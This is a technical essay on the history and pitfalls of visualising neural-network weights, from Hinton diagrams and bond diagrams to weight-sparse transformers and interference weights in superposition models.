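In the either-or network that Rumelhart and McClelland printed, the hidden unit has input weights of −6.4 and −6.4 and an output weight of −9.4, and it comes on when neither input is on. In the twin network, the hidden unit has input weights of 6.4 and 6.4 and an output weight of 9.4, and it comes on when at least one input is on. The twin's output bias is lower by 9.4, and its two direct weights are still −4.2. A Hinton diagram of the twin has three of its five squares in the opposite colour, and a reader would correctly describe its hidden unit as an "either" detector, while the original has a "neither" detector.

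Hinton reports that one unit in the family-relationships network learned to encode nationality, another encoded generation with three values, and a third encoded the branch of the family tree. His drawing puts the weights from the 12 English people in a row above the weights from the corresponding Italians. A nationality unit with white squares above and black squares below would separate the nationalities just as well if the colors were reversed, so the contrast between the rows is meaningful, but which nationality gets the white squares is arbitrary.

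The flip preserves relative signs within a unit but not between units. For example, the two large weights of a shifter detector always match in colour, though both are black in the flipped version. In the mirror-symmetry network, flipping one of the two hidden units gives both the same input weights, so that only their biases and output weights differ. Before the flip, their input weights are opposite, which looks like a deliberate division of labour.

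This freedom depends on the squashing function. If the function ranges from −1 to 1 and is symmetrical about zero, flipping a unit still reverses its bias and its input and output weights, but leaves the biases of the units it feeds unchanged. Rectified linear units cannot be flipped this way because their activity is never negative, but their weights can be rescaled without changing the network's output.

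Renumbering the hidden units also leaves the network's function unchanged, provided that their output weights move with them. The six hidden units that represent people in the family network have 720 possible orders and 64 combinations of sign flips, which give 46,080 different-looking diagrams of the same function. For the shifter's 24 hidden units, there are about 10³¹.

### Comparing two training runs

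Comparing two diagrams square by square usually fails even when two runs have found the same solution. Suppose one run ends with hidden units whose input weights are (4, 1) and (−1, 3), and another ends with (1, −3.2) and (3.9, 0.8). Comparing the first units with each other and the second units with each other gives cosines of 0.06 and −0.12. Comparing each unit in the first run with the other unit in the second gives 1.00 and −1.00, because the second run has the same two units in reverse order, with the sign of one flipped. Averaging the weights over many runs would erase the pattern, since each unit would cancel with its sign-flipped copies.

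Matching the units of two training runs makes their diagrams comparable. A program computes the cosine between the weights of every unit in one run and every unit in the other, ignores the sign, and finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. It then reorders the second run's units, flips their signs where needed, adjusts the biases, and draws both diagrams. The best match improves by chance as the number of units grows, so the cosines need a baseline. Shuffling the weights, as Ackley and colleagues did for their encoder's codes, would provide one.

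Matching units by their weights still fails when inputs duplicate each other. The weight pairs (3, 0), (1.5, 1.5) and (10, −7) all compute the same function of two identical inputs, but the cosine similarity is 0.71 between the first two pairs and 0.17 between the last two. Matching units by their activities on the same set of inputs avoids this, though their diagrams will still look different.

| Fault | Weight decay | Normalised inputs | Matching units |
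|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs in different units | makes the result depend on the units | repairs it | no help unless by activity |
| Duplicated inputs | chooses the even split, which looks faint | no help | works by activity, not by weights |
| Input that only cancels noise | no help | no help | no help |
| Flipped signs, shuffled order | no help, unless it also acts on biases | no help | repairs it |
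| Equal squares, unequal deletion cost | removes idle weights only | no help | no help |

Matching hidden units can also reveal real differences between networks. The 1986 symmetry network and cybertronai's are different solutions, because their largest weights are on different inputs and no reordering or flipping of hidden units turns one into the other. Hidden units are harder to match in the compressor of Cottrell and colleagues. They are nearly linear and can be rotated into mixtures of each other, so a one-to-one match may not exist.

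### Forcing most weights to zero

Weight decay makes idle weights small but seldom exactly zero, so most entries in a large matrix remain nonzero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, so that nearly all the weights were zero. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

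After each training step, their method keeps the weights with the largest magnitudes in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts with a full network and gradually reduces the number of weights it keeps, usually over the first half of training. Choosing weights by size did worse than choosing them by saliency in Le Cun and colleagues' test, but here the network goes on learning after each cut. The method still computes corrections for the zeroed weights, so a weight can return if a later correction makes it large enough.

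Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (single neurons or channels) that could still do it with every other node frozen at its average activity. At the same level of performance, the sets from sparse models had roughly one sixteenth as many connections as those from comparable dense models, ordinary models with almost no zero weights.

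One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model does this with 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its first layer of neurons feeds two channels. One is positive after either kind of opening mark, and the other is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one. An attention head, a component that copies information from earlier in the text, uses the first channel to find the opening mark and the second to choose the closing mark. Gao and colleagues drew this as a wiring diagram with positive and negative weights in two colours, and it is about as easy to follow as the five-weight diagram of the either-or network.

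They also used a circuit to predict a failure. The model computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. A long list should therefore lower the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger support for a reading of the weights than a neat diagram, because the prediction could have been wrong.

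Sparsity rules out the rotations that are possible in the photograph compressor, because a rotation that mixes channels would fill in the zeros. The order of the channels is still arbitrary, and so is the sign of a channel like the one for quotation marks, because flipping the sign of every weight that writes to it or reads from it leaves the network's output unchanged.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, partly because graphics processors do most of their arithmetic on solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. For a fixed total number of weights, making a model sparser also makes it worse at predicting text. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights predicted text better and had more readable circuits, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens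 of millions of nonzero weights. They think that such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. One of the project's researchers wrote in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that weight sparsity guarantees that there is no interference, meaning stray connections between features, but at a "terrible cost".

Small circuits can also be wrong. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on simple English stories and again found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. It found about 30 nodes that were right more than 95% of the time, while the sensible version with "he" and "she" needed about 10 nodes.

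In another test, the model had to choose between "him" and "her" in sentences with two names. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs met the performance target. Many of the resulting circuits always chose wrongly when both names had the same gender, whereas the full model was right 81% of the time. The search had not included such sentences. Some nodes also changed their role when he removed the rest of the network. One was negative for female names in the reduced model and positive for male names in the full one. Drori blames the search procedure and draws no conclusion against sparse training. He also replaced the missing nodes' activities with zero, where Gao and colleagues used the average, and suspects this made his circuits less faithful.

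In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights without choosing tasks. They sampled nonzero weights from four models. For each weight, they set it to zero, recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for those places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". A rule passed if it applied to no more than half of the text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

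| Model | Weights with a passing rule, same text | Weights with a passing rule, ten fresh samples of text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse, stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense, stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, general text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the cleanest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The drop from the first column to the second shows how easily a plausible description can fit a weight by accident, especially in a dense model. Even in the best case, 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count the zeros as explained when they claim more broadly that most parameters in these sparse models are interpretable. Changing the language model that writes the rules moved the percentages by as much as 30 points but did not change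 the order of the four models.

The method shows when a weight matters but not what it computes. It can still distinguish the roles of different weights in a unit that looks simple from outside. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has only nine nonzero input weights, which would appear in a Hinton diagram as a row of nine squares on a blank background. The rules suggest that different weights handle one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, which the size and colour of the squares would not reveal.

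## Displays that added wiring, activity and learning over time

A Hinton diagram gives every weight a cell in a grid, and the reader has to work out from the cell's position which two units the weight joins. It also shows only one moment of training. In 1989, Wejchert and Tesauro criticized the grid for being only indirectly related to the network's structure and for representing change poorly. They devised one display to address each problem. Other researchers went on to display the activity of the units and the behaviour of the whole network.

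### Triangles along the connections

Wejchert and Tesauro's bond diagram shows each unit as a disc at its place in the network, with the disc's area proportional to the unit's threshold. Triangles run from each disc towards the units it connects to. A triangle's length represents the size of the weight, and its colour gives the sign, red for positive and blue for negative. The program could also draw each weight's rate of change instead of its value, to show which connections were changing fastest.

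Their simplest example was the majority task, in which the output should be on when more than half of the inputs are on. The finished network has positive weights of roughly equal length and one large disc for the output. With five inputs and equal weights w, three active inputs give 3w and two give 2w, so the threshold must be near 2.5w, or half the sum of the weights. The drawing shows this balance, but so would a Hinton diagram with five equal white squares and a larger black one for the bias.

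The bond diagram shows more on the symmetry task. In an easy version, each row of inputs is either symmetrical or has every unit differing from its mirror image. One mirrored pair is then enough to decide, and the trained network relied on just one. In the general version, the network has to tell symmetrical rows from all others. Its weights form a hierarchy, with the strongest on the outermost pair and weaker ones on the other pairs, much like the doubling weights that Rumelhart and colleagues printed. According to Wejchert and Tesauro, which pair has the strongest weights depends on the random starting weights. This is consistent with cybertronai's retrained network, in which the innermost pair was strongest.

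The hierarchy describes the strength of the weights, not the order in which they formed. Wejchert and Tesauro watched the animation to see that order. The signs of the weights into the hidden units settled early, and training then adjusted their relative sizes. The researchers concluded that the early stage of training was the most critical.

According to the survey from WPI, strong weights in a bond diagram need large triangles that take up much of the screen, and biases are hard to compare with weights because weights are drawn as triangles and biases as discs. Doubling a weight doubles the length of its triangle, while doubling a bias makes its disc only 1.4 times as wide.

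Wejchert and Tesauro could run the display in real time on an IBM workstation for networks of up to about 30 weights. Speed set that limit, and a faster graphics machine handled larger networks. The next obstacle would have been legibility, since the symmetry network has 14 weights but the family-relationships network would need 576 triangles.

### A path through the space of weights

The trajectory diagram follows a single unit through training. Each of the unit's input weights gets its own direction in the plane, like the spokes of a wheel. The program draws every weight as an arrow along its spoke, pointing backwards if the weight is negative, and adds the arrows:

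point = Σₖ wₖ (cos θₖ, sin θₖ)

where θₖ is the angle of spoke k. As training changes the weights, the point traces a path, and its colour shows the network's error.

If the six spokes of a hidden unit in the symmetry network are 60 degrees apart, the weights that Rumelhart and colleagues printed for one hidden unit (14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2) put its point 14.2 from the centre. The other hidden unit has the same weights with the signs reversed, so its point is equally far from the centre on the opposite side.

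In Wejchert and Tesauro's successful runs, the paths of the two hidden units either ran in opposite directions or tended to match each other. These are two versions of the same solution, since a logistic unit and its sign-flipped twin can do the same job.

In most of the failed runs, one hidden unit followed a normal path, but the second took a completely different one early in training. Some of the weights into the second unit had the wrong sign, and the learning rule could not correct them. Wejchert and Tesauro suggested starting the units in the right directions. The idea is worth testing, since 10 of cybertronai's 30 runs on this task stalled.

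The diagram reduces six numbers to two, so many different sets of weights share a point. If the spokes are evenly spaced, adding the same amount to all the weights does not move the point, because the added arrows cancel. The point for a majority network would therefore start and finish near the centre, although all the weights had grown. Paths that separate show that the weights differ, but different weights can also produce paths that stay together. The colour is also hard to interpret, because the error depends on every weight in the network and the point reflects only those into one unit.

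### Weights multiplied by activity

Neither the bond diagram nor the trajectory diagram shows how often the unit at the sending end of a weight is on. In 1989 Sanger proposed analysing contributions instead of weights. As Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, explain his method, a contribution is the product of three numbers:

contribution = w × y × s

Here w is a weight to an output unit, y is the sending unit's activity on a particular input, and s is +1 if the output should be on and −1 if it should be off. A positive contribution pushes the output towards its target.

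In this made-up example, two on–off hidden units feed the same output. The figures leave out the factor s.

| | Rarely active unit | Busy unit |
|---|---|---|
| Output weight | 6 | 2 |
| Share of inputs that turn the unit on | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2 |
| Average of weight × activity | 0.03 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of weight × activity | 0.42 | 1 |
| Weight × activity when the unit is on | 6 | 2 |

A Hinton diagram draws the rare unit's weight with three times the area of the busy unit's, although the busy unit has far more influence over the whole data set. The standard deviation of a unit's contribution measures that influence better than the mean, because the network's bias could supply any constant amount. But on the one input in 200 that turns the rare unit on, that unit probably decides the answer, which an average over the data does not show.

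Sanger applied the method to a small version of NETtalk, Sejnowski and Rosenberg's network for turning text into speech sounds. He computed a contribution for every combination of output unit, hidden unit and input, then took slices through the resulting three-dimensional array. A slice for one output unit shows how the hidden units contribute to that output, and a slice for one hidden unit shows which outputs it affects. He used principal components analysis to look for patterns in each slice.

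Shultz and Elman extended the method to networks that add their own hidden units during training and whose inputs also connect directly to the outputs. They wrote that Hinton diagrams were often most notable for their complexity and for how much they varied between networks trained on the same problem. Contributions were more consistent between networks. In a graded version of the either-or problem, three networks reached different solutions, but in each one the 100 training inputs fell into four clusters of 25, one for each quadrant of the input space. In networks that compared the sum of two numbers with a third, the hidden unit mainly separated "equal" from "unequal". It wasn't needed for the addition because the units already sum their inputs.

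A weakness of the analysis is that the size of a weight cannot affect the result, though size was half the reason for using contributions. Shultz and Elman ran the analysis on the correlations between contributions, and multiplying a variable by a positive constant doesn't change its correlations. A weight is constant once training has finished, so its sign can affect the components but its size cannot. The rare unit's weight of 6 would give the same result as a weight of 0.06.

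The factor s causes another problem. In one task, the networks had to tell apart two interlocking spirals, where every point (x, y) on one spiral has a counterpart (−x, −y) on the other. The networks seemed to treat counterparts alike, but at least part of this symmetry comes from the definition of a contribution. Moving to the counterpart reverses both the input and the target, so a direct connection from an input contributes the same amount for both points, whatever its weight. Shultz and Elman themselves suspected that scaling by the target obscured the results, and Shultz and Oshima-Takane (1994) left the scaling out in *Analysis of unscaled contributions in cross connected networks*.

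There are also many more contributions than weights, because each output weight has one contribution for every training point. Networks for the spirals typically had 12 to 19 hidden units, which with the two inputs makes at most 21 output weights, not counting the bias. With 194 training points, that gives up to about 4,000 contributions. The reader sees only a scatter plot of the main components and has to work back from it to the units.

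### The region where a unit is on

Craven and Shavlik's *Visualizing Learning and Computation in Artificial Neural Networks* (1992) surveyed the displays then in use. Besides Hinton, bond and trajectory diagrams, it covered hyperplane diagrams and response-function plots, which show the space of possible inputs instead of the network.

A hyperplane diagram draws the boundary where a unit's total input is zero. On one side of it the unit is more on than off, and on the other side more off than on. With two inputs, the boundary is the straight line

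b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = 0

For Rumelhart and McClelland's either-or network, the four possible inputs are the corners of a square. The hidden unit's line cuts off the corner (0, 0), the only input that turns the unit on. In this network, the output's total input depends only on x₁ + x₂, so the output is on in a diagonal band that contains the corners (0, 1) and (1, 0) but not the other two. The drawing shows why the network needs a hidden unit, because no single straight line can separate those two corners from the others.

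This display avoids some faults of the squares, because renumbering the hidden units leaves the set of lines unchanged and flipping a unit's signs only swaps the two sides of its line.

Drawing a unit's decision boundary as a line doesn't show how steeply the unit responds, because dividing all the weights and the bias by 10 gives the same line. A response-function plot shows the steepness by plotting the unit's activity at every point of the input space as a shade or a height. With the network's input weights of −6.4, the hidden unit's activity falls from 0.9 to 0.1 over about half the width of the square. With the weights and bias divided by 10, the same fall would take almost five widths, and all four corners would have similar shades.

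Pratt and Nicodemus (1994), in *Case studies in the use of a hyperplane animator for neural network research*, animated the lines of the hyperplane diagram as two-input networks learned. They reported that the animations led them to new algorithms for pruning networks, for transferring what one network had learned to another, and for training on positive examples only. They planned to use two-input networks to find ideas and larger problems to test them. Bayeswatch's *GINN* (2018) is a later interactive version that shows the boundaries of rectified linear units during training. The boundaries of units in later layers branch where they meet those of earlier layers.

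Both kinds of plot are easy to draw for two inputs but hard for more. A unit in Hinton's digit recogniser has 256 inputs, so its boundary has 255 dimensions. One could vary two inputs and hold the rest fixed, but there are 32,640 possible pairs, and each plot would depend on the values chosen for the other inputs.

Plate and colleagues (2000), in *Visualizing the Function Computed by a Feedforward Neural Network*, plotted the effect of each input on the output of a whole network, such as one that relates lung cancer risk to smoking and drinking. Their method uses only inputs and outputs, so it works on any predictive model. Two networks with different weights but the same behaviour would give the same plot, which removes the problem of comparing training runs. However, the plots don't show how the hidden units compute the output.

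### Networks that start from rules

Craven and Shavlik also described a way to make the weights themselves easier to read. In their knowledge-based networks, approximately correct rules determine the layout and the starting weights, and training then corrects them.

A unit's starting weights can express a rule. For the made-up rule "D if A and B but not C", the unit for D could have weights of 4, 4 and −4 from A, B and C, and a bias of −6. Its total input is then 2 when the rule holds and at most −2 when it doesn't. If training changes C's weight from −4 to −0.3, the data gave little support for the exception. A reader of the Hinton diagram starts with a hypothesis about each row and can compare the trained squares with the starting ones. In an ordinary network, the starting weights are random and carry no such information.

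Craven and Shavlik attributed the greater clarity to combining the pictures with the link to symbolic rules. The risk is that a unit keeps its label after training has changed its role. Towell and Shavlik's *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* provides a check for this by extracting rules from trained networks of this kind. On problems from molecular biology, the rules were nearly as accurate as the networks, and a wrong reading of the units would probably have made the rules less accurate. The approach needs someone who already knows roughly how to solve the task, so it could not have helped with Plaut and Hinton's edge network, whose hidden units had no names to begin with.

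### NVIS

The main criticism of the bond diagram from Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI) was that it leaves out the units' activities on a specific example, which makes it hard to see how a network solves a problem or fails to. Matthew Streeter wrote the program NVIS there to fill this and other gaps. In the figure in the *Introduction* to his project report, the diameter of a white circle inside each unit shows its activity, and the lengths of coloured lines show the weights, with cyan for positive and red for negative. The drawing shows activity and weights separately, so the reader has to multiply them to find the signal that each connection carries.

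One network drawn in *NVIS* (Streeter, Ward and Alvarez, 2001) predicts house prices. Its weights are positive in every layer after the first, as a slide on *Extracting domain knowledge* notes, so the signs of the input weights show the direction of each input's effect. More crime lowers the predicted price, and more rooms raise it. This reading holds if each unit's output rises with its total input and all the weights leaving an input have the same sign. An input with a positive weight to one hidden unit and a negative weight to another could raise or lower the predicted price.

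NVIS also displayed learning by a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of networks, discards the worst and breeds replacements from the rest with random changes to the weights. The program drew family trees of these networks. Streeter (2000, *Conclusions*) credited it with unexpected insights into how such populations drift, though his evidence was his own use of the program.

WPI's prototype drew every connection in a fully connected network as a line between units on a circle, and it scaled poorly in experiments with 30 and 60 units. If every unit connects to every other in both directions, 15 units have 210 connections and 60 units have 3,540. To fit a whole population on the screen, NVIS had a *Compact matrix representation*, with one grid for each layer of weights and one row for each receiving unit. It used the same colours as the wiring diagram but did not draw the wiring.

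### Wiring, weights and data together

*Opening the Black Box* (Tzeng and Ma, 2005) criticized earlier displays for mostly showing networks without the data. Its main example classifies points in an MRI scan of a head. Each point has 11 inputs: its brightness, how sharply the brightness changes there, the brightness of six neighbours, and three coordinates. When the user clicks on a point, the program colours the input and output units by their values and draws the more important connections thicker. For one point outside the brain, position and brightness mattered most. For a point inside it, almost every input mattered except the sharpness of the change.

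They criticised NVIS for drawing weights directly, because a large input weight has little effect if the hidden unit's output weight is small. Their remedy was to multiply the two weights along each path from input to output. To rate the inputs over a set of data, they turned the products into shares, dividing each one by the total for its hidden unit:

share of input i in hidden unit j = |wⱼᵢ vⱼ| / Σₖ |wⱼₖ vⱼ|

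where vⱼ is the unit's output weight. In this formula, which Tzeng and Ma adapted from an earlier method by Garson, vⱼ appears in every term above and below the line and cancels.

The effect can be large. Suppose that one hidden unit has input weights of 4 and 1 and an output weight of 0.1, and another has input weights of 1 and 4 and an output weight of 5. Adding up the shares makes the two inputs equally important, while adding up the products gives the second input 79% of the total. The published formula adds up the shares, so it removes the correction the products were meant to make.

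The adjustment for the data also looks wrong. Tzeng and Ma note that an input with small values needs a large weight to have the same influence as others, the problem of units described in the last section. They write that they divide each weight by the input's average, but this would exaggerate the difference in weights, while multiplying would remove it. The mistake may be only in the paper's description and not in the program.

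Some tests supported the program's output. In a network with 20 hidden units that recognised brain tissue, the lines from the brightness and sharpness inputs were too faint to draw. Networks trained without those two inputs had about the same error as networks with all 11, and a network with only those two did badly. Tzeng and Ma explain that a large enough network can compute both quantities from the neighbouring points, and that with a small hidden layer the two inputs became more important than the neighbours. The picture therefore shows only which inputs one network uses, and another network may use different inputs for the same task.

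In another network, they removed the four hidden units that appeared smallest in the display. This reduced the computation needed for classification by 15% and changed the result by about 0.5%. Removing four random units would have been a useful comparison.

The most practical finding came from plotting the data without the weights. A chart of inputs and outputs showed that all the points the network was unsure about had high values of one coordinate, while the training examples had only low values. The remedy was to add training examples, which a drawing of the weights could not have suggested.

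Tzeng and Ma then tried a larger network, a spam filter with 100 hidden units and 82 inputs, each a word or phrase. "Free" and "need" appeared as large units, and "information", which was about as common in ordinary mail as in spam, appeared as a very small one. "Http" occurred in nearly all the spam but was also common in other mail, and it appeared smaller than "free". These sizes could partly reflect chance, because the network had 8,200 input weights and learned from only 400 messages.

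At this size the lines were tangled. Tzeng and Ma also drew the inputs in a separate panel, arranged by how often and how consistently each term appeared in spam. The panel keeps the size and colour of every input unit but omits the hidden units and all the connections.

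## Drawing weights and features in deep networks

Tzeng and Ma's spam filter had only one hidden layer, but it already had more weights than they could draw. The image classifiers of the 2010s have many hidden layers and millions of weights. Researchers still drew these networks' weights as images in almost the same way, but only for the layer that takes pixels as input.

### First-layer filters

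Hinton still recommended drawing weights in his 2010 practical guide to training restricted Boltzmann machines, in which connections run only between visible and hidden units. For data with a layout in space or time, he advised displaying each hidden unit's weights to the visible units to see which features it had learned. He warned that giving each hidden unit its own scale can badly mislead a reader, and he described greyscale pictures as less pretty than false colour but much more informative. He also recommended weight decay, partly because it improves the pictures by shrinking useless weights and making the rest smoother. Penalizing the sizes of the weights instead of their squares drives many of them to exactly zero, and in image models it often leaves small, sharply bounded patches.

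Two years later, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton printed the 96 first-layer filters of the network that made deep learning the standard method in image recognition. Each filter covers 11 by 11 pixels and has separate weights for red, green and blue, so its 363 weights can be shown as one small colour picture. The network ran on two graphics processors with few connections between them. The filters on one processor came out mostly colourless and those on the other mostly coloured. This happened in every run, but which processor got the coloured filters varied, because the numbering of the processors is as arbitrary as the numbering of individual units.

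Hinton's advice applies only where the visible units have a layout, and deeper layers lack one. In a network with shared filters, the copies of one filter across the image form a channel. A second-layer filter that covers 5 by 5 positions and reads 500 channels has 12,500 weights. The 25 positions still correspond to places in the image, but the 500 channels have no natural order and, unlike the first layer's three input channels, don't correspond to colours. In a fully connected network, the positions don't correspond to places either. A Hinton diagram of such weights shows only that a unit has, for example, a large positive weight from unit 212.

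### Images that excite a unit

One way to visualize units beyond the first layer is to search for inputs that excite them instead of drawing weights. Erhan, Bengio, Courville and Vincent did this in 2009 with back-propagation. They kept the weights fixed and computed how a unit's activity would change if each input value changed slightly. Then they moved the input a small step in the direction that raised the activity, held its overall length fixed, and repeated. For a unit connected directly to the pixels, the procedure ends at the weight image, by the preferred-input argument. For a deeper unit, it produces a picture that no single row of weights contains. This picture may depend on the starting point, because a deep unit can have several inputs that each excite it more than any nearby input does. Such methods are called feature visualization.

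Zeiler and Fergus started from real photographs instead, in work that first appeared in 2013. Their "deconvolutional" network maps a unit's activity on a photograph back through the layers to the pixels. Hohman, Kahng and colleagues write in *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (2018) that this work is often credited with popularizing visualization in machine learning and computer vision, although research on visualizing neural networks "started well before".

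Like the response-function plots of the early 1990s, both methods show what a unit responds to but not how the weights produce that response. They also handle polysemantic units badly, because these units respond to several unrelated patterns and a single picture will usually show one pattern or a blend.

### Labelling both ends of a weight

In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) combined feature visualization with the weights. They compared a trained network to a compiled computer program, with the weights as its low-level instructions. Someone who reverse-engineers a program has to name the values in its registers, and they wrote that feature visualizations are in effect automatic variable names for neurons. They thought weights were not very interesting without such names.

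Their examples come from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. The weights between two of its filter layers form an array with four indices: horizontal offset, vertical offset, input channel and output channel. Fixing both channels leaves a small grid, which they drew as a heat map. They chose the input channels with the largest weights to a unit and put a feature visualization of the input channel at one end of each heat map and one of the unit at the other. For two related families, such as a set of curve detectors, they drew a grid of these heat maps, one for every pair.

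They also sliced the same array by position. At each position, a unit has one weight for each input channel, and feature visualization can produce an image for that combination of weights. For a unit that detects cars, the images show windows in the upper positions and wheels in the lower ones. This works only if the unit responds to one kind of feature at each position.

A quicker method needs no feature visualization at all. It is a variant of non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table with the product of two much smaller ones:

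W(position, channel) ≈ Σₖ A(position, k) × B(k, channel), with k = 1, 2, 3

Each k stands for a fixed mixture of channels. The picture shows A, using red, green and blue for the amounts of the three mixtures at each position. The 12,500 weights in the example above become 25 coloured cells. These are the false colours that Hinton warned about, although here the hue shows which mixture of channels a position depends on. A reader cannot tell from the picture what the red mixture responds to. Voss and colleagues offered the method mainly as a check that units are learning some spatial structure.

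The method revealed an unexpected pattern in networks that end with global average pooling, which replaces each channel by its average over the whole image. In the last few filter layers of these networks, all the weights form horizontal bands. Voss and colleagues called this weight banding and gave no explanation in that article. Pooling discards position, so the layers just before it may have to encode vertical position in some other way. A reader can see the bands across many units at once, and could test this explanation by retraining the network without the pooling.

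### Multiplying through the layers between

Often the informative connection is between units that are two or more layers apart. Some networks also squeeze many channels through a narrow layer to save computation, and the units there tend to be polysemantic. Voss and colleagues skip such layers by using expanded weights, the product of the weight matrices on either side. For an input unit i, an output unit o and the units h between them,

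expanded weight = Σₕ w(o, h) × w(h, i)

This would be exact if the units in between passed on their total input unchanged. In practice, Voss and colleagues replace each nonlinear step with the closest linear one and have the software compute the gradient.

One unit in the network detects black and white in the centre of its receptive field. Its largest direct weights come from units that distinguish black-and-white from coloured areas. The expanded weights from one layer further back are simpler to interpret, as together they detect an absence of colour in the centre.

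Expanded weights can also hide a connection completely. In a small made-up network, an input x feeds two rectified linear units, with a weight of 1 to one and −1 to the other, and both feed the output with a weight of 1. The expanded weight is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so x appears to have no effect. But the output is the absolute value of x, which rises whenever x moves away from zero. Voss and colleagues found similar cancellation in boundary detectors, which respond to a change from fine to coarse texture in either direction. Fine texture excites these detectors in some contexts and inhibits them in others, and the expanded weights add up to hide both effects. They suggested two partial remedies, which were to take the gradient for one particular image or to search for the largest gradient that any image can produce.

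Choosing the largest weights to draw is risky because size is an imperfect guide to importance. In 1989, Le Cun and colleagues found that deleting weights by size did more damage than deleting them by saliency. Voss and colleagues wrote that they did not know how much of the explanation depended on the long tail of small weights. Factorising the weights avoids the choice, but the resulting mixtures can be polysemantic too. For a boundary detector, one mixture contains detectors for both directions, which a reader needs to tell apart.

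### Five features in two units

Even with correct labels at both ends, a weight can be large for no useful reason. Elhage and colleagues gave the background to this in 2022, in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Here a feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French". A network can store more features than it has units if it gives each one a direction in the space of unit activities and lets the directions overlap. This is superposition. Their small model compresses the features x into fewer numbers h and then tries to recover them:

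h = Wx  and then  x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU is the rectified linear function. The matrix U = WᵀW holds the effective weight from every feature to every other. An ideal network would have ones on the diagonal of U and zeros elsewhere.

With five features and two units, training can settle on five directions 72 degrees apart. The effective weight between two features is then the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the others. A Hinton diagram of U would have five full white squares on the diagonal, ten small white squares and ten large black ones. A reader would conclude that half the pairs of features inhibit each other strongly. The task does not require this inhibition, since the features are independent and the network only has to copy them.

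If feature 1 is on alone and every bias is −0.31, its own output is 0.69 and all the others are 0, because the bias cancels the small positive weights and the rectification removes the negative ones. If features 1 and 3 are on together, each receives 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which the bias cancels, while feature 2 between them receives 0.62 and comes on by mistake. This error matters little when features are so rare that two are seldom on together.

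Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) named these unwanted entries "interference weights" in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, a note they described as very preliminary, more like a lab meeting talk than a finished paper. They trained a model with 100 features and 20 hidden units twice from different random starts, then plotted each effective weight in one run against the same weight in the other. The weights that the task requires were clearly positive in both runs, while the interference weights were unrelated between runs.

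That comparison does not require matching hidden units, because U has one row and one column per feature, and the data determine which feature is which. Renumbering the hidden units, reversing their signs or rotating them into mixtures leaves WᵀW unchanged, since (RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀW for any rotation R. This removes the arbitrary arrangement of hidden units that made the 1980s diagrams hard to compare between runs and the individual rows of Cottrell and colleagues' photograph compressor hard to interpret.

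In that simple model, the useful weights are also the large ones, so a reader could just ignore the rest. Olah and colleagues therefore built a second model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, that had to copy an invented circuit of sparse connections. Its useful and interfering weights overlap in size, as the weights of features in real language models seem to. To separate them, they proposed deleting one weight at a time, measuring the error again, and counting the weight as useful if the error rose by more than a small threshold. This takes far too much computation for a large model, so they also tried simpler measures, including the size of the weight and its average effect over the data.

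### A large weight that never helps

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for the same thing in a trained transformer with one layer and about 2.9 million weights. Its parts all communicate through a list of 256 numbers. They replaced the layer's hidden units with 4,096 features, which are more specialised and are learned by a second network called a transcoder. They then multiplied out the weights between tokens (words or pieces of words), positions, features and predicted next tokens. Following earlier work at Anthropic, they call these products virtual weights. There are about 331 million, roughly 100 times as many as the model's own weights.

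Their first example is the model's completion of the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the correct token after "IN" is "E". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the next token is the one to "utions". In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight can only make predictions worse.

Turner and colleagues gave every virtual weight an effectiveness score, an estimate of how much the model's predictions would change without it. They also measured helpfulness, the change in prediction error when they removed the weight, but only for some of them, because it takes much more computation. Effectiveness is

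½ × average over the text of Var(a)

where a lists what the weight adds to the score of each possible next token, and the variance gives each token its predicted probability as a weight. If a virtual weight w runs from a token directly to one predicted token with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p)w². A weight of 5 to a token with a probability of one in a million then scores 0.0000125 where it applies, and a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.08, which is 6,400 times as much. A Hinton diagram would give the useless weight five times the area of the useful one.

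For such a weight, this is also the saliency defined by Le Cun and colleagues, ½hw². Here h is the curvature of the prediction error with respect to a token's score, which equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that token.

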